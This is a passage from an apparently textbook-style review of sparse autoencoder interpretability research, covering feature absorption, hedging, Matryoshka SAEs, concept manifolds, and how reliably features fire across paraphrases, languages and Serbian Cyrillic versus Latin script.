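To test real language models, Chanin and colleagues used spelling, because a word's first letter is never in doubt. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at the new word. For each letter, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a concept in activations. They then picked the SAE feature whose encoder row was most similar to the probe. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google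 DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

None of the SAEs matched the probes. In one SAE from layer 3, the best feature for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and its maximum is 1). This feature did not fire on "short", and a feature for variants of that one word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

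A small overlap with a probe might be a coincidence, so the team tested whether it affected the model's answer. They set one feature at a time to zero and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score for the other letters. The drop was above 6 for the "short" feature and well below 0.5 for every other feature. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature, setting the feature to zero had no significant effect. Within this SAE, the "short" feature therefore carries the information that "short" begins with S.

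### Measuring absorption

To count such cases across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure for each letter:

1. Find the main features. Start with the one that best predicts the letter, and add another as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main feature is silent.
3. On these words, estimate the effect of setting each other feature to zero.
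4. Count a case of absorption if the most influential feature has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of absorption cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right. The first step matters because a letter may have two legitimate features, such as one for capital L and one for lowercase l, and a word that activates one should not count as a failure of the other.

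Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The SAEs covered both L1 and TopK designs. Absorption rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs and varied widely by letter. The measured rates are probably underestimates, since the procedure ignores partial absorption and absorption by several features at once. The procedure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it writes the answer, so changing activations at the original word has little effect.

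Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, revised the metric to remove these limits. Instead of intervening on the model, they measure how much of the probe's direction each feature supplies. If $w$ is the probe direction, scaled to length 1, the score for a word is

$$A = \frac{\sum_{i \in abs} z_i\, d_i\cdot w}{\sum_{i \in abs} z_i\, d_i\cdot w \;+\; \sum_{i \in main} z_i\, d_i\cdot w}$$

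where "main" is the set of main features for the letter and "abs" the set of absorbing ones. If the main features contribute 2 units of "starts with S" and the absorbing features contribute 3, the score is 0.6. Words on which the main features already supply the full amount score 0, and the SAE's overall score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

The revised metric works at every layer and captures partial absorption, but it no longer counts misses. An average of 0.5 could mean that the main feature does not fire on half of the words, or that it fires on all of them and supplies half of the signal. With the published settings, any other feature that contributes positively can count as absorbing, so the score also includes many small contributions that the original procedure would have excluded.

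Karvonen and colleagues applied the tests to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. ReLU SAEs had the most absorption and Matryoshka SAEs the least. Widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features increased absorption in every design, although only slightly for Matryoshka, and the trend continued in Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million features. Over the same range, reconstruction improved and language models found individual features easier to label, so a researcher who chose an SAE by those two measures would tend to pick one with more holes in its general features.

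### What happens as dictionaries grow

A larger dictionary has room for more specific features. In a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) became three features in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text, which is an example of *feature splitting*. The larger dictionary no longer has a feature for the general concept, but if the split is clean, a researcher can find the pieces and add them together.

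As an SAE gets wider, a general feature often remains but stops firing on examples that have gained their own features. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of increasing width on a small language model of children's stories. The SAE with 300 features had one that fired on female words, including "she", "her", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on Lily and Sue, which each had their own feature. Someone inspecting these three features would not learn that the model treats Lily as a female name.

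In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of width more systematically. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and *atomic*, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on layer 8 of GPT-2, and added two from Gemma Scope.

*Stitching* tests whether inserting features from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one improves reconstruction. It usually does if the inserted feature has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller SAE, which implies that the smaller SAE was missing information. Inserting a feature that resembles an existing one usually makes reconstruction worse, because the stitched SAE counts the same information twice. These related features have to be swapped as a group, and the replacements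 from the larger SAE generally represent the same information with fewer active features.

Small SAE dictionaries are incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure" and has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary. Both SAEs reconstructed activations worse where this feature fired than elsewhere, but the gap was about twice as large in the smaller SAE, which lacked the feature.

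Large dictionaries also learn features for combinations of concepts. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes independently, six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two firing at a time. A dictionary with nine features can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square". This dictionary is sparser because only one feature fires at a time, but it has no general feature for blue.

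Leask and colleagues looked for composite features by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 features and was trained on GPT-2. The second had 2,304, with about four active for each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a broader test, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and used it to pick the feature out of five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

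The capital E is consistent with absorption, since a feature for a specific name has taken in the direction for its first letter. The evidence for composites in general is less complete. The second SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the four wrong answers in the multiple-choice test were random features, so a rough match would often have been enough to pick the right one. The second SAE also has its own sparsity constraint, so its parts may not be the model's real units. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not identify canonical units either, and that they studied only two models and no very large dictionaries. They advise trying several widths and choosing one for the task.

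These changes with width are also why the stable core of features described in the previous section depends on dictionary size. SAEs of one width may consistently learn a feature for female words, while SAEs of a larger width may just as consistently learn one for female words other than Lily and Sue.

### Too narrow, or too sparse

A small dictionary avoids some absorption but introduces a different problem, called *feature hedging*. When an SAE has fewer features than the model has directions, a feature can reduce reconstruction error by including a little of the other concepts that tend to occur with its own.

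The earlier example shows the effect if the dictionary has room for only one feature. Let it fire at 1 whenever the parent $u$ is present, and let its decoder direction be $u+hv$. On the 20% of tokens with only the parent, the squared error is $h^2$. On the 5% with both it is $(1-h)^2$. The average error is therefore

$$0.20\,h^2 + 0.05\,(1-h)^2$$

which is lowest at $h$ = 0.2. A pure parent feature has an average error of 0.050, and the contaminated one 0.040. The best value of $h$ is the probability of the child given the parent, so the stronger the correlation, the greater the contamination. For two concepts that merely tend to occur together, the encoder can also pick up part of each, and the feature may then fire where only the wrong one is present.

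Reconstruction error causes hedging, even without a sparsity penalty. Sparsity causes absorption, but only if the dictionary has a spare feature to take over the cases where the more specific child concept applies. A wider dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption more likely, so no width avoids both.

The number of features allowed to fire has a similar effect. If it is lower than the number of directions the model is using, the features that fire must represent several things at once. Chanin and colleagues found that very sparse SAEs had first-letter features with high precision and low sensitivity, while SAEs with many active features had the reverse. The best balance, averaged over the alphabet, was around 25 to 50 active features per token in the first half of Gemma 2 2B, and 50 to 100 in the second half. But rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest SAEs, while other letters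 needed more active features. Since no single setting was right for all 26 letters, one is unlikely to be right for concepts in general.

SAEBench shows the same conflict between tasks. Sparser SAEs often have more interpretable features, while less sparse ones reconstruct better and have less absorption. Two of the tests of how well features separate concepts gave their best results with more than 400 active features, far above the usual range of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, and suspect that stricter sparsity forces several concepts into one feature.

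### Concepts that lie on a curve

In the examples so far, each concept had its own direction, which the SAE failed to find. Some concepts may not have one. Leask and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Joshua Engels and co-workers that the days of the week form a loop in GPT-2, which appears when one reconstructs the activations for weekday names from a certain cluster of SAE features. A concept whose instances fill a curve or a surface is called a *concept manifold*.

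Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, centred on the origin. Any direction in the plane of the circle has a negative dot product with at least three of them. A feature with that direction as its encoder row would not fire on those days unless its bias was so large that it also fired on unrelated tokens. Real activations for the days may also share a component that marks them all as days of the week. One feature could detect that component, but it would not distinguish Monday from Thursday.

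An SAE can cover the circle in several ways:

- Seven features, one per day. This is very sparse, but nothing in the list of features shows that Sunday comes between Saturday and Monday.
- Four features, pointing up, down, left and right. Any day is a sum of at most two of them, but each one responds to a group of neighbouring days that has no ordinary name.
- Three features, 120 degrees apart. These also cover the whole plane, and one can turn all three by any angle without losing the ability to reconstruct every day.

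None of these is the correct list. The loss may favour one at a given width and sparsity and another at a different setting. The features can also be rotated, and this kind of ambiguity can make them differ between seeds.

A quantity that varies continuously around the circle has infinitely many values, so it can't have one feature per value. If $n$ evenly spaced features each cover their own arc and fire alone, the largest squared error is $\sin^2(180°/n)$, which is 0.19 for 7 features, 0.05 for 14 and 0.01 for 28. Adding features cuts the circle into smaller arcs and reduces the error, however many features there already are. This would look like feature splitting, even though there was no general feature to split.

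In such cases it makes sense to study the whole group of features that covers the curve, and it is a mistake to ask whether any one of them matches "day of the week". SAEBench gives some indirect support for this, because it finds that the advantage of SAEs over a standard baseline (principal components, the directions in which activations vary most) grows substantially when a classifier can use five features instead of one. The advantage would also grow if SAEs had merely split ordinary concepts into pieces, so this result is not evidence of curves in particular.

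### Matryoshka SAEs and later designs

Absorption happens because the parent feature can rely on a more specific feature to do its work. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, takes that help away. Bussmann and colleagues gave theirs 65,536 features in a fixed order and required it to rebuild each activation five times: from the first 2,048 features alone, then from the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally from all of them. The loss adds up the five errors. (The ordered SAEs in the previous section take this idea further.)

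In the worked example, suppose that the smallest level contains the parent feature but not the child. If the parent stays silent on "short", that level cannot represent the word at all, and its squared error rises from 1 to 2. Absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty, but it now adds to the error, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty is heavy.

On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features per token, the difference was large:

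| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | standard | about 50% longer |

Bussmann and colleagues found that the model's predictions were about as good with reconstructed activations from either design, at least with larger numbers of active features. The Matryoshka SAE for children's stories kept a general feature for female words alongside specific ones for Lily and Sue. On SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs did best at removing one concept from a classifier while leaving others intact. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the problems of large SAEs come from a short-sighted objective and may have simple solutions.

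The improvement is real but seems limited. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other SAEs above 200 active features, and that part of their advantage disappeared on the smaller Pythia 160M. The nesting protects a parent feature only from children in later levels. If both are among the first 2,048 features, every level that includes one includes the other, and the usual incentive for absorption returns. The absorption test also covers only first letters, so a design could do well on it and less well on concepts that nobody has labelled.

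Nesting also brings back hedging, because the inner levels are narrow dictionaries by design. If the first level in the earlier example has only the parent feature and the second adds the child feature, their errors sum to $0.40\,h^2 + 0.05\,(1-h)^2$, which is lowest at $h = 1/9$. The parent feature fires on all of its tokens, but its direction now contains some of the child. This value of $h$ is lower than the 0.2 of a dictionary with one feature, but in an ordinary SAE with two features, hedging would not reduce the error at all. Something similar may explain the poor results of Matryoshka SAEs on the artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, although BatchTopK and JumpReLU did no better there.

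Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that features in a Matryoshka SAE can still be redundant or composite, and that another training run may not produce the same ones. Their method trains a Matryoshka SAE, scores the features in its smallest level by their effect on the model's next-token loss, and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total. These features become the *core* of the next SAE, which includes them in every level. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 features had been kept in both of the last two selections, and SAEs built around them did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench tests.

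The repeated selection is weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds, because each round copies and freezes the core features' encoder weights, so the next SAE does not have to discover them again. It does relearn their decoder directions and biases, and a feature must still be useful to be kept. During these rounds the core is also exempt from the sparsity limit, which removes some of the pressure that causes absorption but lets many core features fire on the same token. The core contains only 197 of the dictionary's 65,000 features, so most specific concepts depend on the rest.

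*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder instead, using *matching pursuit*, an older algorithm that chooses features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. This suits hierarchies because the algorithm can choose a general feature first, then a specific one to account for the remainder. But choosing in sequence does not by itself prevent absorption. If the dictionary already contains the merged feature from the worked example, its dot product with the activation for "short" is 1.41, compared with 1 for the parent feature, "starts with S". The algorithm therefore picks the merged feature first, which leaves no remainder, so it stops without choosing the parent.

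## Whether features survive rewording, translation and a change of script

Chanin and colleagues could find the gaps in first-letter features because a word's spelling determines whether the feature should fire on it. Most concepts have no such clear rule, so researchers take texts on which a feature fires, write or translate new ones with the same content, and check whether it fires again. Most of the common features they have tested are reliable on similar English text, but in one study features missed a third of cases when the same content appeared in Serbian Cyrillic. That figure depends heavily on how researchers choose the features and what they count as a miss.

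### A sensitivity test without labels

An obvious test would be to ask a language model for texts that match a feature's label. But if the feature then stays silent, the label may be at fault. A feature labelled "fruit" that really responds to watermelons will miss every text about pears. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by leaving out the label. Their test has four steps:

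1. Run 2 million tokens of ordinary text through the model and collect 15 short passages on which the feature fires. Ten are the strongest cases, and the other five come from a sample weighted by activation strength. Each passage contains the token on which the feature fires and ten tokens on either side.
2. Show the passages to GPT-4.1-mini, with the firing tokens marked. Ask it for ten new texts that keep whatever the examples have in common and vary only in the ways the examples vary.
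3. Run the new texts through the model and the SAE.
4. Compute the share of new texts on which the feature fires. This is its sensitivity score.

When the team also gave GPT an automatically written label in early trials, the new texts activated the feature less often, apparently because many labels were too general.

The score does not fully measure sensitivity to a concept, because the new texts resemble ones that already activate the feature. If all 15 passages contain the word "watermelon", the new texts probably will too, and a feature that detects only that word will get a perfect score. The test can also miss gaps caused by absorption. If a feature for words beginning with S does not fire on "short", its score falls only if GPT happens to write "short". The score therefore measures how reliably a feature fires on the kind of text already known to activate it, and a feature with a low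 score is unreliable even there.

### How often well-labelled features fail

Tian and colleagues first applied the test to a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features and kept those that passed two filters. A feature had to fire often enough to supply 15 passages, which removed rare features. It also had to fire on at least 90% of those passages after the researchers cut them to 21 tokens, which removed features that depend on longer context. This left 2,061 features, about a fifth of the sample.

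Most of these features did well. Of the 1,347 with a detection score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (under 2%) had 0.2 or less. Chance probably explains few of these low scores, because a feature that fires on 90% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less on ten independent texts only about once in 600 tests. So a good label does not guarantee good sensitivity, but among common features that respond to short passages, few fail severely. The test gives no information about the other four fifths of the sample, which include the rare features.

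A low score could also mean that GPT wrote poor texts. To check, the researchers showed human judges several passages that activated a feature, followed by one more text, without revealing where that text came from. The judges rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, and only one "unrelated". They rated 83% of 24 real activating passages "indistinguishable". They rated all 16 control texts, which had been written for other features, unrelated or only weakly related.

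This is good evidence that most of the misses are real, although the samples are small and at least one of the researchers helped with the judging. A few failures may still come from the texts. Eight well-labelled features did not fire on any of their new texts, and the researchers suspect that for three of them GPT put the key word at the very start, where it has no preceding context. A feature may also consistently detect something narrower than the apparent concept, based on a regularity that human judges overlook. Even so, anyone who had read its examples would have expected it to fire.

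### Sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow

Wider dictionaries have less sensitive features. In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million, so the share of similar texts that a feature misses roughly doubled. The trend remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire, and when they changed the cut-off for shortened passages. But the averages cover only the features that passed the filters, which were 49% at the smaller width and 21% at the larger.

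Absorption, which also increases with width, probably explains part of the decline, but perhaps not all of it. The researchers also tested seven SAE designs at widths from 4,000 to 65,000 features. Sensitivity fell with width in all of them, including the Matryoshka design, which has much less absorption on the first-letter test. At a given width, sensitivity was higher in SAEs that let more features fire at once, which agrees with the first-letter results.

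### Replacing one word

GPT could reuse the words in its examples, so Tian and colleagues' test reveals little about whether a feature survives a change of wording. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested this with synonyms in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They had GPT-4.1-mini produce 50 versions of each input, each with one word replaced by a synonym, and compared the most active features before and after. The inputs were mostly 5 to 30 tokens long. To bring out their content, the researchers added the words "The previous sentence is about" after each input and read the features at the end.

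When one word was replaced with a synonym, 66–73% of the most active features stayed the same on average, depending on the model and SAE. For both Gemma models, slightly more features changed in the wider dictionary. Small edits have a considerably larger effect when they are chosen to disturb the features.

However, the synonyms did not switch any of the individually tested features on or off. For each input, the team tested whether the five most active features would turn off and whether the five least active would turn on. These features are the least likely to change, because a strongly active feature needs a large drop in activation to turn off, and some of the least active ones may never activate on any input. The synonym test therefore shows that the set of active features changes while the most prominent ones persist.

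Losing 30% of the active features is not necessarily a fault. A feature for the word "physician" should stop activating when "doctor" replaces it, and only features that supposedly track the meaning should stay active. The overlap between whole sets of features cannot distinguish the two kinds. To tell them apart, researchers have to change a text's form while keeping its meaning fixed, and follow individual features.

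### One language in two scripts

Serbian is well suited to testing whether features survive a change of script because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Simple rules convert one script into the other without loss, so the two versions of a sentence have the same words in the same order. Karne (2026) used this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* to separate the effect of script from the effects of wording and language.

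The study used 300 sentences, on subjects from news to travel, from FLORES+, a public collection of professional translations. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Each version was paired with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script. A language model wrote the English paraphrases and translated them. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected 4% in English, 9% in Russian and 29% in Serbian, usually by changing one to three words.

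Karne ran these texts through Gemma 3 27B, a model with 62 layers, and recorded which SAE features fired on the last token of each text. The SAEs had 16,384 features, with roughly 10 to 20 active at a time. The overlap between two sets of active features, $F$ and $F'$, is their *Jaccard index*,

$$J = \frac{|F \cap F'|}{|F \cup F'|},$$

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. If two texts each activate 20 features and share 15 of them, the union has 25 features and the index is 15/25 = 0.6. The averages over all layers were:

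| What differs | Texts compared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| Everything, including meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

With 20 active features per text, an index of 0.39 means that about 11 are shared, and 0.13 means about 5. Those 5 presumably include features that fire on very many texts regardless of content. The English sentence and the Russian paraphrase have only their meaning in common, so the extra overlap is evidence that some features track content across languages. It was largest in the lower-middle layers, where the index reached 0.57. The comparisons ranked similarly on smaller Gemma models and on Llama 3.1 8B, although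 the overlaps on Llama were lower.

Two sets of equal size that share a fraction $s$ of their members have a Jaccard index of $s/(2-s)$, so Karne's 0.63 for paraphrases corresponds to about 77% shared. Li and colleagues found 66–73% shared when one word was replaced with a synonym. Paraphrasing a whole sentence therefore seems to have displaced slightly fewer features than replacing one word. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, layers, dictionaries and text lengths, but it shows that a figure such as "30% lost to a synonym" is not a fixed property of SAE features.

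### What features miss in Serbian

Karne then tested individual features. To qualify, a feature had to fire on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, which is some evidence that it responds to content. It also needed a label that describes content, such as "tourism". Karne took the labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, and used a language model to filter out those that describe a script, a language or particular tokens. For each qualifying feature and sentence, Karne checked whether the feature also fired on the other versions of that sentence, and counted a miss if it did not.

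| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The features were sensitive to content, since they were inactive on 77–96% of unrelated sentences. In deeper layers, they became more reliable on English paraphrases but less reliable on Serbian, and the gap between Cyrillic and Latin script widened. At layer 16, the difference between the scripts was well within the margin of error. At layer 53, features missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as Latin ones (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). The gap appeared in every topic, and paraphrasing the Serbian sentences changed the miss rates by only 1 to 3 points, so a few awkward translations do not explain it.

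A layer 40 feature labelled "mice" fired on a sentence about four-month-old mice in English, Russian and Serbian written in Latin script, but did not fire when the Serbian was written in Cyrillic. The label alone gives no reason to expect this. Conversely, another layer 40 feature, labelled "ceremony", fired on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about crowds watching a ceremony on screens in Rome, but not on the Latin version.

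Smaller models had higher miss rates. At about the same relative depth, and with labels from the same language model, features missed the two Serbian versions 54% of the time on average in Gemma 3 1B, 33% in the 12B model and 26% in the 27B model. (The 27B figure is lower than the table implies because the table uses labels from a different language model and therefore a different selection of features.) Features may carry over better in larger models, but three sizes from one family are not much evidence for a trend.

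### What counts as a miss

These miss rates are not rates at which features overlook a concept, for several reasons.

Selecting features that fired in English and Russian favours those two languages. Suppose each feature has an 80% chance of working in any given language and, where it works, fires on 90% of versions of a sentence. A feature that has fired in English and Russian works in both, so it misses only 10% of new versions there. In Serbian it still has only an 80% chance of working, so it misses an average of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. If a researcher had selected on Serbian and Russian instead, English would have had the 28% miss rate. A gap of this size can therefore arise even if features are equally likely to work in every language. Karne acknowledges the problem and describes the differences between languages as upper bounds.

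The comparison between the Serbian scripts does not have this problem, because neither Serbian version was used to select the features. The selection used an English text in Latin script and a Russian text in Cyrillic. Russian is much closer to Serbian than English is, so if the selection favoured either script, it was probably Cyrillic, but the Cyrillic version did worse.

The way the test selected features may even hide failures from someone who chooses a feature by reading English examples. Nearly half of the features active on a typical English sentence were inactive on its Russian paraphrase, so they could not qualify for the test. Many of them may respond only to English words, but any that people had taken for content features would have counted as further failures.

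Karne also read the features only at the last token, which in most such sentences is a full stop. By then the model has processed the whole sentence, and its deep layers are predicting what comes next. A feature for mice might fire on the Serbian word for mice but not at the full stop, which would count as a miss even though checking every token would have caught it. Karne tried both averaging over all tokens and taking the maximum, but only for the overlaps between sets, not for the miss rates. These methods separated related texts from unrelated ones less cleanly than the last token did.

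A different feature may also fire in place of the missing one. For example, Anthropic's main Arabic-script feature did not fire on the Arabic prefix "al-", but another feature did. Karne suggests that a more general feature might fire instead when the model is less certain about a rare form of the text, but did not check which features fired.

Finally, the sentence may not contain the concept named in the label. Karne examined 60 misses by hand. The label described the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the concept was clearly present in only 42% of the sentences and partly present in another 17%. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. This is inconsistent, but it is not a failure to detect emergency preparedness.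 Karne did this check alone and knew which script each feature had missed. Karne did not do the same check on sentences where features did fire, so the 42% cannot be used to correct the miss rates.

The miss rates from layer 31 onwards change little when the label no longer has to describe content. The experiment therefore measures how consistently a feature responds to different versions of a sentence, whatever its label. The difference between Serbian scripts is solid evidence of inconsistency, because the two versions differ only in their letters. It is weaker evidence about how often a well-labelled feature would fail to detect its concept somewhere in a text.

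### Grammatical features shared by many languages

The overlap in meaning between English and Russian suggests that some features work across languages, and a study of grammar supports this. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examines concepts such as plural number, past tense and grammatical gender in 23 languages. The study used two models with 8 billion parameters each. Llama 3 was trained mostly on English text, and Aya 23 was built for those 23 languages.

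The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept, such as the past tense, in each language, using activations from the middle layer. They then estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the probe's answer and kept the 32 most influential. For the same concept, the overlap between two languages was as high as 50% by the index that Karne used, which means they shared about 21 of their 32 features. One feature in Llama 3 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

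The probes also relied mainly on the shared features. Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of the Llama 3 probes to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. The overlap between different grammatical concepts was much lower, at 14% on average, so the features were not simply responding to grammar in general. Results for Llama 3 and Aya 23 were similar, so balanced training data made little difference.

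This is strong evidence that languages can share features, but it does not show that the shared features are sensitive. A feature can rank among the 32 most influential in every language and still miss many plurals in each. The probes used activations summed over all the tokens in a sentence, so a feature that missed one plural noun could still signal the plural by firing on another. Grammatical number and tense are also among the most common properties of text, and the training data contain far more examples of them than of mice. Brinkmann and colleagues' results are compatible with Karne's, because a feature can be shared by many languages and still fire less consistently in some than in others.

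### Hindi in Latin letters

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found much less sharing of features between scripts. The study converted text in Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters and compared the features associated with the original and romanised versions. The overlap was typically below 0.3, and it did not rise in the middle layers, where one would expect the model to represent meaning rather than spelling. The overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi led to a largely different set of features.

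Karne's overlap between scripts was 0.73, so the two studies seem to contradict each other. The main reason for the difference is probably that they count different features. Verma and colleagues look only at features that are specific to a language. If $P_k$ is the share of tokens in language $k$ on which a feature fires, they convert these shares into proportions $p_k = P_k / \sum_j P_j$ and compute the entropy

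$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k .$$

A feature that fires only on Hindi has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally often in ten languages has an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3. To qualify, a feature must have low entropy and, for at least one language, fire in 98% of the examples and on at least 10% of the tokens.

A feature for mice would fail these tests, because most sentences do not mention mice and a good feature for mice would fire in many languages. The features that pass detect a language itself, so it is not surprising that a Hindi detector depends on the Hindi script. Shuffling the words in each sentence changed which features were selected much less than changing the script did, particularly for languages with their own script, as one would expect if these features respond to characters and words. The study therefore shows that these models have few features for "Hindi in any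 script", but not whether features for a topic carry over from one script to another.

Some features passed in both scripts, so script-independent features exist even in this selection. They carried more information about a language's family, grammar and sounds than features tied to a single script, and they seem to be more abstract.

The texts also differ in how natural they are. Karne points out that automatically romanised text is largely artificial, so it gives a model an unfamiliar form as well as a different script. Both Serbian scripts are in everyday use, so Serbian is the better test of the effect of script alone.

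### Whether rarity is the cause

Karne proposes that features are less reliable on forms of text that were rare in training. The miss rates do follow the estimated frequency of each form on the web:

| | English | Russian | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of web pages | 40–45% | 6–7% | about 0.14–0.19% | about 0.06–0.08% |
| Tokens per word | 1.24 | 1.88 | 1.98 | 2.26 |
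| Missed at layer 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The Serbian figures come from splitting an overall share of 0.2–0.27% between the two scripts, using a 2016 estimate that Serbian use is about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic. All the figures describe the web, and Gemma's training data may have a different mix.

Rarity could plausibly cause misses by weakening feature activations until they fall below their firing thresholds. In these JumpReLU SAEs, half of the active features at layer 31 were at no more than 1.67 times their threshold. If the model represented the same content 40% more weakly in Serbian Cyrillic, that half would stop firing even though the content was still represented. Karne did not measure whether this happens, but comparing encoder values just below the threshold could test it.

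The pattern in the table has possible explanations other than rarity. Ranking the four forms by tokens per word gives the same order as ranking them by rarity. The selection of features also partly matches this order, since it favoured English and Russian over Serbian. Karne found that differences in token count explain only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the Serbian scripts, but did not repeat this test for the miss rates. Rarity may also cause the higher token counts, because tokenisers usually give common words a single token and split rare ones. Only the comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids the selection problem, and one pair cannot establish a general relationship with frequency.

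Verma and colleagues conclude that the separation between features for the two scripts is a lasting property of how the models work, not a result of too little training on romanised text. The larger models in their study, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, could translate romanised text fairly well, yet the features remained separate. But a model can translate a rare form correctly while representing it more weakly or through different features. Good translation rules out only the stronger claim that the model cannot read the text, which Karne does not make.

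Serbian Cyrillic may have been rare in the language model's training text or in the SAE's. If it was rare only in the SAE's, the model could represent the content well and the SAE could still miss it. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on mostly English text and still found features that work in many languages, so a lack of non-English text in SAE training does not prevent sharing, at least for common grammatical concepts. Whether it makes shared features less sensitive is unknown. Researchers could test this by training two SAEs on the same model, one with much more Serbian Cyrillic than the other, and comparing their miss rates. If the extra text made no difference, the cause would more likely lie in the language model. None of these studies varied the amount of training text in this way, so rarity remains a reasonable hypothesis that fits the data.

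## Why features fire on similar-looking words instead of the concept

In Serbian, features failed to fire even though the concept was present. Features also fire where the concept is absent, often because a word looks like one that belongs to the concept. Ronge and colleagues found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B labelled "references to coffee" that fires on the word "coffin".

### Coffee, coffins and Morocco

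Ronge and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's results hold for a public model. They used Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and took the features' labels from Neuronpedia. In their first test, a layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" correctly fired on "coffee" and "espresso" in a passage about a café, and on coffee words in German and Japanese translations. It missed some specialist terms, such as "portafilter" and "ristretto". They then wrote sixteen sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, from quantum physics to a mug of dark roast, and the feature's average and maximum activation rose with each level.

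The layer 29 feature that fires on coffins fires on the token "coff", which begins both "coffeeshop" and "coffin", in a passage that mentions both coffee shops and coffins. It does not fire on the coffee terms in the café passage, because Llama's tokeniser treats "coffee" as a single token. Anyone who used this feature to find texts about coffee would therefore get texts about funerals and miss the café passage.

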